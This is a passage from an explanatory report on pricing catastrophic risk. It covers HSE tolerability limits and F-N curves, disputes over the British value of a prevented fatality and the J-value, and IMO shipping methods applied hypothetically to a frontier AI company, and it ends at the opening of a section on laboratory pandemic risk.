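The total benefit is £8,200. With a proportion factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to £82,000. HSE later updated the values in its published checklist, raising the benefit to about £9,300 and the maximum to about £93,000.

Even after the tenfold bias towards safety, this comes to less than £4,000 a year, a very small sum for entirely removing the risk of a disaster that kills 20 people. Halving the risk would justify half as much. At today's VPF of £2.5 million, the deaths alone would justify £125,000, which still wouldn't pay for much engineering at a chemical works.

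The maximum is proportional to the frequency, and HSE accepted that estimates of frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, the maximum would be £930,000, and if it were 1 in a million, £9,300. An error of that size could determine whether the company buys a new shutdown system or does nothing.

The example also counts only injuries and deaths. In comments that UKOPA (2025) has put online, pipeline operators objected that clean-up costs were missing and that lost business and reputation can dominate such an analysis. The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 injured more than 40 people and killed nobody, but according to HSE the inquiry estimated its economic impact at £1 billion. A 1 in 4,000 chance of losing £1 billion has an expected cost of £250,000, about 27 times the value that the example puts on all the casualties.

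HSE's rules account for part of this. An operator must subtract the cost of the damage a safety measure would prevent from the cost of the measure, and can count savings to the emergency services as a benefit. But HSE did not require companies to consider their reputation or share price. A company protecting its own finances might therefore spend more on preventing explosions than the value of the lives at risk would require.

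### The limit for accidents that kill many people

For risks of this kind, HSE has a separate upper limit, the Canvey Island figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. This is one point on an F-N curve, but an inspector might need to assess a site where an accident could kill 10 people, or 500. HSE therefore extended the point into a line with an assumed slope of −1, which means that accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare.

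The formula for such a line is F = C ÷ N, where C is a constant. At HSE's point, N is 50 and F is 1/5,000, so C = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01. The limit is therefore:

F = 0.01 ÷ N

Accidents that kill at least 10 people may happen no more than once in 1,000 years, and those that kill at least 1,000 no more than once in 100,000 years.

To find the expected deaths per year of a site exactly on the limit, the analyst adds up F for every N from 1 to the largest possible accident. This works because F at each N counts all accidents that kill N or more. An accident that kills three people appears in the total at N = 1, N = 2 and N = 3, so it counts three times, once for each death. If the worst accident kills 1,000 people, the sum is:

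0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.01 × 7.49 ≈ 0.075 expected deaths a year

This agrees with HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, which puts the boundary at a "potential loss of life" of 75,000 deaths per million years. The guidance puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at 520, which matches a line a hundred times lower if the worst accident kills 100 people.

The sum in brackets is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of deaths in the largest accident, plus 0.58, so it grows very slowly. Making the worst accident ten times deadlier adds only about 0.023 expected deaths a year. The table extends HSE's line far beyond the industrial accidents HSE intended it for. The last column is the expected deaths multiplied by UKOPA's ceiling of £25 million.

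| Deaths in the worst accident | Highest permitted frequency of an accident that large | Expected deaths a year on the limit | Most the operator would have to spend a year to remove all the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 0.052 | £1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 0.075 | £1.9 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million years | 0.144 | £3.6 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion years | 0.234 | £5.8 million |

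An activity that could kill everyone on Earth would be allowed only about three times as many expected deaths as one that could kill 1,000 people. This is an extremely strict limit on frequency, and forecasts for AI-assisted biological attacks concern death tolls towards the bottom of the table. But the figures in the last column are tiny. For an activity just inside the limit, the price per death averted would never require spending more than £5.8 million a year to protect the whole human population. The limit, rather than the price, therefore provides almost all the protection against the largest accidents.

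There is very little evidence for the lower rows. They are extrapolated, using the slope, from a single point that HSE judged from one group of industrial sites. HSE said that past incidents supported a slope of −1, but those incidents aren't evidence of how a limit should treat a million deaths.

HSE did not fully enforce the line at chemical sites either. Its withdrawn guidance called the region above it "uncomfortably high", but said its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones might follow when old plant needed replacing. The other, stricter circular told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately, and said an operator must adopt a measure if either one showed it to be reasonably practicable. Which circular an inspector followed might therefore have affected how long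 a site had to improve if it posed a small risk to each neighbour but could kill hundreds of them at once.

### Whether anyone can count disasters

All these calculations need an estimate of how often very rare accidents happen. Hopkins (2013) argued in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* that making this estimate for disasters is "impossibly difficult". Hopkins, a sociologist, wrote the paper for the US Chemical Safety Board after the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of a new regulation, and Hopkins asked whether they could do so for a rule requiring offshore operators to produce safety cases.

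The North Sea seemed to offer some evidence that safety cases prevent disasters. In 1980 the *Alexander Kielland*, a floating rig, capsized and killed 123 people, and Piper Alpha followed in 1988. Britain and Norway introduced safety cases in the early 1990s. Robin Pitblado, an expert at the risk consultancy DNV, told Hopkins that two disasters in eight years would suggest about six in the next 25, but there were none. He still considered the numbers far too small to rely on. If the risk had never changed, two disasters in those 33 years would both fall in the first eight by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Pitblado also left out a Norwegian platform that sank in 1991 with nobody on board. If it counts as a disaster, the chance that at least two of the three would fall in the first eight years rises to about 15 per cent.

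The record is no clearer onshore. Hopkins cites a 2006 report for HSE which found no direct evidence that COMAH was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any, because COMAH deals with events too rare for an effect to show up in the statistics.

The European Commission tried to get round the problem when it proposed safety cases for the whole European Union. Injuries and deaths in Britain's offshore industry had fallen by half, so the Commission assumed that the risk of a major accident had halved too. Hopkins rejected this assumption because injury rates mostly measure how well a company prevents falls and similar accidents, and companies have often had very low injury rates just before a disaster.

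Hopkins also suggested oil and gas leaks as better evidence, because they are a necessary step towards many offshore disasters and are common enough to count. Significant and major leaks in British waters fell by at least half after the new rules, so it is reasonable to believe that the risk of disaster fell too, though not necessarily by half. From 2007 to 2009, Norway had lower rates of fires, collisions and loss of control over wells than the United States, but about twice the rate of reported injuries. This supports Hopkins's view that injuries are a poor guide to disasters.

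The objection is weaker for a single plant than for a whole system of regulation. An engineer can estimate how often a plant might explode without ever having seen one explode. Bulloch calculated the frequency of a detonation at ICI from the failure rates of a valve and a shutdown system, which both fail often enough to leave a record. Such an estimate can still be badly wrong if the engineer overlooks a way for the plant to fail, or if one fault disables two safeguards that were supposed to be independent. But it can be checked piece by piece, and it improves as the company collects more data on its equipment.

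HSE expected operators to protect people even without a reliable estimate of how often an accident would happen. When the uncertainty was large, or the worst accident could kill many people, it expected them to adopt any measure that seemed reasonable at first sight. In uncertain cases it applied the precautionary principle even to unlikely dangers, as long as there was a plausible account of how serious harm might occur.

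## The survey behind the British value of a prevented death

British operators judge the cost of a safety measure against the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which goes back to 167 interviews in late 1997. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, split the choice between money and the risk of death into steps that people could think about more easily.

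Earlier surveys had asked people directly what they would pay for greater safety, with odd results. In 1982 the Department of Transport asked 1,103 people what they would pay for a safer coach or car. Of those who would pay something, more than a third gave the same amount for two different reductions in risk. In a 1991 survey, the average answers implied that preventing six injuries, each with full recovery in a few months, was worth more than preventing one death. Jones-Lee helped to run both surveys, and his 2013 paper with Spackman, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, calls the 1991 result "simply not credible".

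The official VPF before 1997 was partly a political compromise. M. Q. Dalvi, an economist at the department, calculated that the typical answers from 1982 implied a value of about £890,000, but recommended £500,000. The higher figure would have given safety more weight relative to faster journeys in road planning. The department adopted £500,000 in 1988 and raised it each year.

### From an injury to a death

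The 1997 interviewers used people's answers to other questions to work out the price those people put on a small change in the risk of death. They never asked anyone to state that price.

1. Price an injury. The interviewers described a road injury that meant two weeks in hospital and 18 months of gradual recovery. They asked what respondents would pay for a quick and certain cure, and how much compensation they would want for suffering the injury. The average answers were £5,258 and £33,746.

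2. Compare the injury with death. Respondents imagined that they would die without treatment and had to choose between two treatments. One left them with the injury and carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The other restored them to health within days but was riskier. They sorted cards showing different risks to find the point where they could not decide, which was 41 in 1,000 on average.

3. Chain the answers together. In theory, the value of avoiding the injury lies between the two amounts in step 1. For someone who gave the average answers, it comes to about £10,500. This person would accept an extra 40 in 1,000 risk of death to escape the injury, so death is about 25 times as bad. The value of preventing their death is then £10,500 × 25, or about £263,000.

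But the researchers chained each person's answers separately before averaging, which gave a much higher figure. The answers of someone who priced the injury at £10,500 but would accept only a 2 in 1,000 risk of death would imply a value of about £10.5 million, forty times as much, so a few cautious people could dominate the average.

The average value of a prevented death was £2.98 million under one assumption about how people's satisfaction rises with wealth and £2.74 million under another. The medians were £460,000 and £370,000. One person's answers implied a value of more than £235 million, which accounts for over half of the £2.98 million average. Without that person and another whose value exceeded £15 million, the averages fell to £1.26 million and £1.03 million. The averages also exclude 16 people who refused any extra risk of death, because their answers implied an infinite value.

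The researchers told the government that any value from £0.75 million to £1.25 million would fit their findings. The government chose the midpoint, £1 million, which was about 10 per cent above the figure it was already using. The survey was therefore consistent with the existing VPF, but the answers varied so much that many other values would have fitted too.

### The attack and the reply

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at the University of Bristol, wants the government to abandon this VPF. In *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, Thomas and Waddington (2019) say that the VPF has "lost credibility" because the survey's own data show that the chained method is invalid. They also quote Wolff and Orr's objection that researchers would need a reliable direct measure of what people would pay to check the chained answers, and would not need the chain if they had one.

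To check consistency, the researchers added a milder injury and asked respondents what risk of the more serious injury they would accept to avoid the milder one. This linked money to death through two injuries instead of one. The longer route produced average values about eight times as high as the shorter route. Even after the researchers removed the 15 most extreme answers, its averages were 60 to 70 per cent higher.

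In 2013, before Thomas's main criticism appeared, Jones-Lee and Spackman called this result disappointing but not "grossly unreasonable". They said errors had probably built up along the longer chain and that the official figure came from the direct route. This is a fair defence of using the direct route, but it leaves doubt about the survey answers, since consistent preferences should give much the same value by either route.

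The researchers who ran the survey published two replies to Thomas in 2015, and Thomas and a colleague answered both. In *Valuing safety*, Jones-Lee and Chilton (2017) still maintained that the criticisms were "in the main, ill-founded and somewhat spurious", as quoted by Thomas and Waddington. Each side is defending a method it helped develop. More independent evidence comes from researchers who later repeated the chained method with a large, nationally representative sample of parents. They found that it had many advantages over asking people directly, but also found anomalies and concluded that nobody yet had a robust method.

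### Pricing life expectancy instead

Thomas's alternative is the J-value, which compares the cost of a safety measure with the extra life expectancy it provides. It needs no survey. It assumes that people's quality of life depends on their income and on how long they can expect to live, and asks how much income they could give up for a longer life without being worse off:

Most it is reasonable to pay per person per year = G ÷ (1 − ε) × (gain in life expectancy ÷ remaining life expectancy)

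G is national income per head. The symbol ε stands for risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Thomas and Waddington set ε at 0.91 for developed countries. J is the actual cost divided by this maximum, so a measure is worth buying if J is 1 or less.

They apply the formula to an imaginary chemical plant beside a town of 10,000 people. An accident killing 100 residents would happen once in 1,000 years. A protection system would make such an accident a hundred times rarer for 25 years, at a cost of £9 million plus £30,000 a year in maintenance. Spread over the residents' average remaining life expectancy of 41.64 years, the cost comes to £33.90 per person per year.

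The system would lengthen the average resident's life by 2.75 days. With national income of £29,008 per head, the formula gives a maximum of about £58 a year for this gain. J is therefore £33.90 ÷ £58, or 0.58, and the operator should buy the system.

The ordinary British test gives the same answer. The system costs £390,000 a year, spread over 25 years, and prevents 0.099 deaths a year, so its ICAF is about £3.9 million. The proportion factor is 1.6, far below UKOPA's limit of 10. The unprotected plant's risk would be ten times HSE's limit for accidents that kill 100 people, so the case for reducing it doesn't depend on either calculation.

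For this plant, the J-value would justify spending up to about £6.8 million per death averted, which is well above the VPF but well below UKOPA's ceiling of £25 million. Adopting the J-value without a proportion factor could therefore make operators spend less on safety, even though Thomas argues that the VPF is too low.

Jones-Lee and Spackman would go further and drop the factor while keeping the VPF. They point out that the official value has risen about fortyfold in real terms since the 1950s and now reflects what the public says it wants. They also cite a 1954 House of Lords judgment in which the test was only whether precautions were disproportionate, without the word "gross". If the courts and regulators agreed, the ceiling would fall from £25 million per death to £2.5 million.

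The main objection to the J-value is that it counts only the total gain in life expectancy and ignores when the danger occurs. Jones-Lee and Chilton imagine a 40-year-old who can halve either this year's risk of death or the risk in the year after turning 80. The risk at 80 is so much larger that halving it adds about six times as much life expectancy, so the J-value implies that the later reduction is worth more. Jones-Lee and Chilton think most people dread an immediate death far more than one in old age.

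Thomas and Waddington reply that the larger reduction would also cost more. If cost is proportional to the reduction in risk, the J-value is 3.33 times higher for the later option, even after discounting, which makes it worse value for money. But the objection was about how much a person would value each reduction. If both cost the same, the J-value would still favour the later one.

Thomas and Waddington's best evidence is that the J-value fits actual life expectancy well in 180 of the 193 countries recognised by the United Nations. This supports the formula's link between income and longer life. It is weaker evidence for how much a company should spend on a particular valve, since people in rich countries also live longer for reasons other than deliberate spending on safety.

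### British and American figures

At least eight government agencies used the VPF, then about £1.8 million, according to the University of Bristol's 2019 announcement of another paper by Thomas, *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life*. The London Economic reported that Thomas's method would raise the VPF to £8.59 million. HSE has formed a group to examine whether Britain needs new large-scale surveys, but the group focuses on the value of a year of life.

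The figures below come from different years and methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Where it applies | Value of one prevented death | Year |
|---|---|---|
| British pipelines (UKOPA) | £2.5 million | 2026 |
| Irish energy industry | At least €3.1 million | 2022 prices |
| European Union railways, average | €3.3 million | 2016 |
| US Department of Transportation | $13.2 million | 2023 |
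| US Federal Emergency Management Agency | $7.5 million | 2020 |
| Australian government | A$5.87 million | 2025 |
| Male factory workers in Ahmedabad, India (research estimate) | $0.64 million | 2018 |

The American transport figure is about four times UKOPA's, partly because the methods differ. American agencies rely mainly on studies of the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, while the British survey was designed to measure what people would pay to avoid a risk. People usually demand much more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. In the 1997 survey, the average compensation for the injury was more than six times the average payment for a cure.

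The way agencies update their figures matters too. The general formula is:

New value = old value × growth in prices × (growth in real income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly the value of safety rises with income. Britain's transport department sets e at 1, so a 10 per cent rise in real income per head raises the VPF by 10 per cent. UKOPA adjusts only for retail prices, which in effect sets e at zero. In the US, each agency sets its own value. The Department of Transportation's value rose from $12.5 million in 2022 to $13.2 million in 2023.

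An agency can also leave deaths out of a cost-benefit comparison by not putting a dollar value on them, which has the same effect as valuing them at zero. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on averted deaths and other health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in the air, saying its estimates of these benefits were too uncertain.

### Deaths in other countries

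A national VPF works for a chemical plant because the people at risk almost all live in one country. People in many countries use the same frontier AI models, and a pandemic or a cyberattack can spread across borders. An analyst who adds up the expected deaths has to choose which country's VPF to use.

Valuing each death at its own country's figure gives more weight to people in rich countries. The European Union Agency for Railways' fallback values for 2016 ranged from about €1.7 million in Bulgaria to €6.5 million in Luxembourg, so one death in Luxembourg would count as much as nearly four in Bulgaria. The American transport value is about twenty times the Ahmedabad estimate. A measure that costs $5 million per death averted would clearly be worth its cost at the American value, but would cost almost eight times its benefit at the Ahmedabad estimate.

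Analysts often lack a local survey and adjust another country's value for income. The result depends heavily on the income elasticity they use. For a country with a tenth of America's income per head, an elasticity of 1 would give a value of $1.3 million. Economists have also estimated elasticities of 0.5 and 0.6, which would give $4.2 million and $3.3 million respectively.

The J-value has the same difficulty, because national income per head is part of its formula. It treats a day of life equally for rich and poor, as Thomas and Waddington say, but only within the group whose average income the analyst uses. Treating the whole world as one group would extend this equality to everyone, but it would also reduce the value of preventing a British death, because average world income is far below Britain's.

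Jones-Lee and Spackman report that richer people are willing to pay more for safety, but that British public bodies use the same value of a prevented fatality (VPF) for everyone on grounds of equality. A company or regulator could use a single value worldwide, though it would have to decide how high to set it. A high value might be hard to defend if poorer countries had to pay for the safety measures, since they may have more urgent needs. That objection is much weaker if a company in a rich country creates the risk and pays to reduce it.

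### Thirty deaths at once

The 1997 respondents were thinking about a road accident that injured or killed them, so their answers don't show whether they would pay more per death to prevent a disaster. Other researchers, some from the same group, have asked the public about this.

In 1994 British Rail adopted a value of preventing a fatality (VPF) of £2 million for accidents that threatened many people or gave them little control, and £715,330 for others. It assumed that people would pay more to prevent deaths in the first kind of accident, and based the difference on expert judgement.

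London Underground surveyed its passengers that year, after the 1987 fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people. Of 222 respondents, 67 per cent disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. When they had to choose between two schemes that would save the same number of lives, 46 per cent preferred to prevent small accidents and 23 per cent large ones. The researchers first calculated that a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times one in a small accident, and a better method of averaging later reduced this to 0.79.

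Even a recent disaster made little difference to people's answers. In a 1998 study, 20 per cent of respondents thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, 31 people died in the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. When researchers repeated the study with regular rail users included, the share rose only to 23 per cent. The rail industry dropped its separate values in 2003.

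Two surveys in 2006, with almost 3,000 respondents between them, found a small premium. Respondents valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision at 1.18 times as much as preventing a single passenger's death in a train accident, and at 1.11 times as much if the cause was a fire in a tunnel. Blame mattered far more, as the value fell to 0.41 times the single-passenger figure for an adult trespasser taking a short cut and 0.33 times for a drunk passenger who fell from the platform.

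At UKOPA's VPF, a premium of 18 per cent would add £450,000 per death. This premium is very small compared with a proportion factor of 10, so these surveys give little support for using a much higher price to prevent accidents on this scale. The surveys didn't cover accidents that could kill thousands or millions. Some of the Underground passengers also answered as they did because they doubted money could do much to prevent large accidents with such unpredictable causes.

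## How shipping turns economic value into a limit on deaths

In shipping, economic value can help set the tolerability limit itself. HSE based its limit for accidents that kill many people on a political judgement about Canvey Island. Maritime safety analysts have instead calculated how many people die in another industry, usually aviation, for each billion dollars it earns, and used that rate to work out how many expected deaths are tolerable for a ship.

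The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, also compares the cost of a safety measure with the deaths it would prevent, much as chemical companies do. The IMO does not use the price from that comparison to calculate its limit on deaths.

### The price test for ships

IMO evaluates proposed rules through a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment. Analysts identify the hazards of a type of ship, estimate the risks, list possible safety measures, compare their costs and benefits, and recommend which to adopt. The procedure was partly a response to the Piper Alpha disaster, according to IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*. Britain proposed it in 1993 and IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). IACS is an association of classification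 societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them.

Governments and industry bodies have since submitted more than 15 studies, on subjects from helicopter landing areas on passenger ships to fires on container ships. IACS credits studies from the 2000s with making bulk carriers safer.

The analyst can rank hazards by giving each accident two scores, using logarithms to base 10:

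Severity index = 3 + log(deaths)

Frequency index = 6 + log(accidents per ship per year)

Adding the scores gives the same ranking as multiplying deaths by frequency. An accident that kills 1,000 people once in 100,000 ship-years scores 6 for deaths and 1 for frequency, a total of 7. One that kills a single person once in 100 ship-years also scores 7 (3 + 4), and both cause 0.01 expected deaths per ship-year. Large accidents therefore get no extra weight at this stage. But Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed warning analysts not to discard a catastrophe because it is extremely rare and has never happened.

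The cost test has two versions. IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024) gives the formulas:

Gross cost of averting a fatality (GCAF) = extra cost ÷ reduction in risk

Net cost of averting a fatality (NCAF) = (extra cost − economic benefit) ÷ reduction in risk

GCAF is another name for the implied cost to avert a fatality (ICAF). NCAF is the same measure with savings, such as avoided repairs, subtracted from the cost. Suppose a better sprinkler system for a ferry's car deck costs $600,000 over the ship's life and prevents 0.1 deaths on average. Its GCAF is $600,000 ÷ 0.1, or $6 million. If it also prevents $200,000 of expected fire damage, its NCAF is $400,000 ÷ 0.1, or $4 million.

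For many years IMO's guidelines gave $3 million as the criterion for both figures, so the sprinklers would not have met it on either figure. The criterion serves as a value of preventing a fatality (VPF), and analysts compare the cost with it without applying a proportion factor. It also covers the injuries that usually accompany deaths at sea, so the guidelines halve it for accidents that cause only deaths.

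The $3 million figure was out of date. It came from a paper that Norway submitted to IMO in 2000, and the guidelines call for updating it every year, either by raising it about 5 per cent or by using the Life Quality Index, a formula that, like the J-value, relates national income to life expectancy. At 5 per cent a year, it would have reached about $7.6 million by 2019. In 2015, Spouge and Skjong calculated that it should be about $7 million and suggested testing results with values from $4 million to $8 million.

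Germany and IACS proposed a threshold of $8.7 million, using 2019 data. IMO's safety committee approved revised guidelines in December 2024 (IMO, *Maritime Safety Committee*). DNV, a classification society, reports in its meeting summary, *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*, that the revision includes an updated threshold, but does not give the amount. At the proposed $8.7 million, the ferry would get its sprinklers. An analyst still using the old figure would reject any measure costing between $3 million and $8.7 million per death averted.

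Germany and IACS want analysts to look at GCAF first, because someone who favours a particular measure can improve its NCAF by counting more economic benefits for it than for its rivals. NCAF is also misleading when a measure saves more than it costs. Suppose two measures each save a net $100,000. If one prevents 0.1 deaths and the other only 0.01, their NCAFs are −$1 million and −$10 million, so the less protective measure looks ten times better. For such cases, Spouge and Skjong prefer net present value, the total discounted benefit minus the total discounted cost.

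### From airline deaths to a limit for a ferry

Neither GCAF nor NCAF can show that a ship is too dangerous to sail. Skjong and Eknes (2002), in *Societal risk and societal benefits*, outlined a way to set limits on societal risk when explicit risk estimates were still new to IMO. Norway had submitted the method to IMO two years earlier. Spouge and Skjong later updated it for the European Maritime Safety Agency.

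The method allows a ship that contributes more to the economy to impose more societal risk, and it requires accidents that kill more people to be proportionately rarer. The steps below use figures for a ferry that carries vehicles and 1,000 passengers.

1. Find the death rate of a reference industry. In 2012, aircraft accidents killed 414 people worldwide and airlines earned $638 billion. After subtracting about 12 per cent of revenue for freight, Spouge and Skjong get 0.73 deaths per billion dollars.

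2. Multiply by the ship's revenue. The ferry sells about $50 million of tickets a year, which gives 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.0365 expected deaths a year, or one every 27 years. This is the benchmark for an average ship of its type.

3. Spread the deaths over accidents of different sizes. The benchmark line on the F-N graph has a slope of −1, like HSE's. Its constant is the expected deaths divided by the same sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is 7.49 if the worst accident kills 1,000 people. This gives 0.0365 ÷ 7.49, or about 0.005.

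4. Set the limits. The risk is intolerable above ten times the benchmark line and negligible below a tenth of it. Between the two, the operator reduces the risk until it is ALARP.

The complete formula for the upper limit is:

F = 10 × q × R ÷ (S × N)

Here q is the reference industry's deaths per unit of revenue, R is the ship's revenue and S is the sum from step 3. For the ferry, F = 0.05 ÷ N, so an accident that kills at least 100 people may happen no more than once in 2,000 years. That is five times as often as HSE's line allows for a chemical site. A ferry exactly on the limit would have about 0.37 expected deaths a year, or one death every 2.7 years.

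The factor of ten puts the benchmark in the middle of a wide ALARP region, and it does not come from the aviation data. A ferry can therefore cause ten times as many deaths per dollar of economic value as the airlines before its risk counts as intolerable.

### How firm the ferry's limit is

The original study chose aviation for its high safety standards and open reporting. Spouge and Skjong did not use the accident record of passenger ships because a few large disasters make the long-term average hard to estimate. The airline figure also fluctuates a great deal. Spouge and Skjong treat 2012 as a representative year, but there were far fewer deaths in 2013 and far more in 2014.

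The original study also calculated a limit for crew, using the rate of deaths at work in Norway and the United States, which was 0.9 per billion dollars of national product. The aviation rate at the time was 5.1. Although the two rates differ by a factor of almost six, the constants were 0.0073 for crew and 0.0089 for passengers, and the study rounded both to 0.01.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The crew calculation used each ferry's total revenue, about $45 million, while the passenger calculation used only ticket sales, about $14 million. If both had used ticket sales, the crew's constant would have been about 0.0023, roughly a quarter of the passengers'. The rounded figure also matched a limit that a consultancy had already recommended in 1996.

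By 2012, airlines had about a seventh as many deaths per dollar as in the early 1990s. But the ferry's permitted number of deaths per passenger fell by only about 13 per cent, because the estimate of annual ticket revenue per passenger rose from $8,200 to $50,000. Spouge and Skjong's figures contradict their explanation that "lower revenue per passenger" cancelled out the stricter airline benchmark.

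The lines are not meant to be applied rigidly. If a ship's F-N curve is above the upper line, this is treated as a sign that cost-effective safety measures may exist, and as a guide to which accidents need attention. The VPF should also influence the decision. This is a much softer limit than HSE's limit for individual risk.

### The same steps for a frontier AI company

Suppose a frontier AI company has annual revenue of $50 billion. At the 2012 aviation rate of 0.73 deaths per billion dollars, its benchmark is 0.73 × 50 = 36.5 expected deaths a year. The upper limit is ten times higher, at 365, which is nearly as many people as died in all the world's aircraft accidents in 2012. The company's revenue would be less than a tenth of the airlines' revenue that year.

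To draw the F-N line, the analyst has to choose the largest possible accident. If it could kill all 8 billion people on Earth, the sum in step 3 is 23.4, and the upper limit is:

F = 365 ÷ (23.4 × N) = 15.6 ÷ N

| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency for the AI company | Highest frequency on HSE's line, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | Once in 64 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1 million or more | Once in 64,000 years | Once in 100 million years |
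| 8 billion | Once in 510 million years | Once in 800 billion years |

The company could cause accidents of any given size about 1,560 times as often as HSE's line allows. HSE meant its line for a single industrial site, so some difference is reasonable for a company that serves much of the world. Both columns extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

The limit also depends on whether the regulator checks only the total expected deaths or the whole line. A total of 365 expected deaths a year would permit one million-death accident every 2,740 years if there were no other kinds of accident. The line would permit one only every 64,000 years, because most of its allowance is for accidents of other sizes. If nearly all the danger from a model comes from one catastrophic scenario, checking only the total would be about 23 times more lenient.

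The limit is proportional to both revenue and the reference rate. The table shows the upper limit in expected deaths a year.

| Company's yearly revenue | Aviation, 2012 (0.73 per $ billion) | Deaths at work, 1990s (0.9) | Aviation, 1990–94 (5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 73 | 90 | 510 |
| $50 billion | 365 | 450 | 2,550 |
| $100 billion | 730 | 900 | 5,100 |
| $200 billion | 1,460 | 1,800 | 10,200 |

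The older rates are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would lower the last two columns. Even then, a regulator could change the result severalfold by choosing a different industry or period. To check whether a company meets the limit, the regulator would also need an estimate of how many deaths the company's models are likely to cause, whereas estimates for ships can start from casualty records.

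### Who pays and who is at risk

Each extra ferry passenger adds both ticket revenue and a person who might drown, so it makes some sense for the permitted number of deaths to rise with revenue. Passengers also choose to buy their tickets, and someone who spent two weeks a year on a ferry at the upper limit would run a risk of dying of about 1 in 70,000.

An AI company's revenue has no such link to the number of people in danger. If an attacker used a model to start a pandemic, most of the victims might never have paid for the model. The aviation rate is therefore a questionable benchmark, because it mostly reflects deaths among people who chose to fly. A rate for bystanders, such as people killed on the ground by falling aircraft, would presumably be far lower.

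HSE has a separate limit for societal risk because a risk that is tiny for each person can still cause many deaths. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, 365 expected deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 22 million each, well below the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. A defender of the method could correctly cite this low individual risk, but it doesn't show that the societal risk is acceptable.

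### What revenue leaves out

Koessler and colleagues treat how to weigh harms against benefits as one of the main decisions in setting a risk threshold. Revenue is a poor measure of those benefits. If scientists use a model to find a new drug, the AI company receives only their subscription fees, while most of the value goes to the patients. A company that gave away an equally useful model would earn nothing from it, so its limit under the formula would be zero expected deaths. A company that raised its prices without losing customers would get a higher limit for the same service.

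Revenue can also overstate a company's contribution. The method is meant to use contribution to gross national product, which excludes what a business buys from other businesses. If an AI company spends half its revenue on chips and rented data centres, it contributes at most half its revenue, and the allowance should shrink accordingly. The shipping version has the same flaw because ferry operators buy fuel, but the error could be larger for a company that spends heavily on computing.

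A more serious problem is that the limit grows with revenue. If the $50 billion company doubled its revenue every year for three years, its limit would rise from 365 expected deaths a year to 2,920, even if its models were no safer. To hold the limit steady, the regulator would have to halve the reference rate every year. Aviation took about two decades to reduce its rate sevenfold, which is slightly less than three halvings.

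A larger allowance might be fair if the benefits really had grown eightfold. But a company's revenue can also grow because it takes customers from a competitor, which adds little benefit for society. In that case the competitor's allowance should fall by a similar amount, provided the regulator recalculates both allowances.

Spouge and Skjong suggest adding a target for reducing yearly deaths across the shipping industry, as road, rail and air transport already have. For AI, a regulator could similarly cap total yearly deaths for all companies and divide that limit among them by revenue. A company could then gain a larger share by growing, but growth across the industry would not increase the number of deaths permitted. The regulator would still have to set the cap on some basis other than revenue.

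### The case for stating the exchange openly

The method at least connects the permitted risk to a benefit, whereas HSE's line for large accidents is the same for a factory that makes medicines and one that makes perfume. Revenue is a crude measure of benefit, but companies already report it and auditors check it. An estimate of an AI model's total social benefit would be easy to inflate.

The revenue method also gives sensible results when companies split up or merge. Two companies that earn $25 billion each are allowed the same total number of expected deaths as one that earns $50 billion. Under HSE's line, each chemical site gets its own allowance, so dividing one large works into two could double the permitted risk.

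Above all, anyone can see how much revenue is exchanged for each expected death and object to it. At the 2012 aviation rate, the benchmark allows one expected death for every $1.37 billion of revenue, and the upper limit allows one for every $137 million. These amounts are the revenue per death in a reference industry, divided by ten for the upper limit. They are neither an ICAF nor a VPF, because they don't measure what anyone would pay to prevent a death. The airline record shows how many people died, but not whether passengers or the public considered that number acceptable.

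A company just inside the limit would still have to apply the price test. At $8.7 million per death, removing all 365 expected deaths would be worth up to about $3.2 billion a year, or 6 per cent of its revenue. Under HSE's line, the equivalent maximum for an activity that could kill everyone on Earth was £5.8 million a year. Because the revenue limit is looser, protection would depend much more on the price per death averted, and so on the company's estimates of what each safety measure would achieve.

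## Pricing the risk of a pandemic started by a laboratory

A ferry operator knows roughly how many people an accident could kill, because they are all on board. But at a laboratory that studies dangerous flu viruses, one infected worker could start a pandemic that reaches anyone on Earth. Between 2014 and 2016, scientists disagreed by a factor of millions about how likely such a pandemic was.

The dispute goes back to 2012, when several research groups reported strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people who catch it. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) explain in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that supporters thought the experiments would help scientists understand pandemics, watch for dangerous strains and make vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident could start the kind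 of pandemic the work was meant to prevent, or that somebody would misuse the results. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments, often called "gain-of-function" research, that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

### From one infection to a death toll

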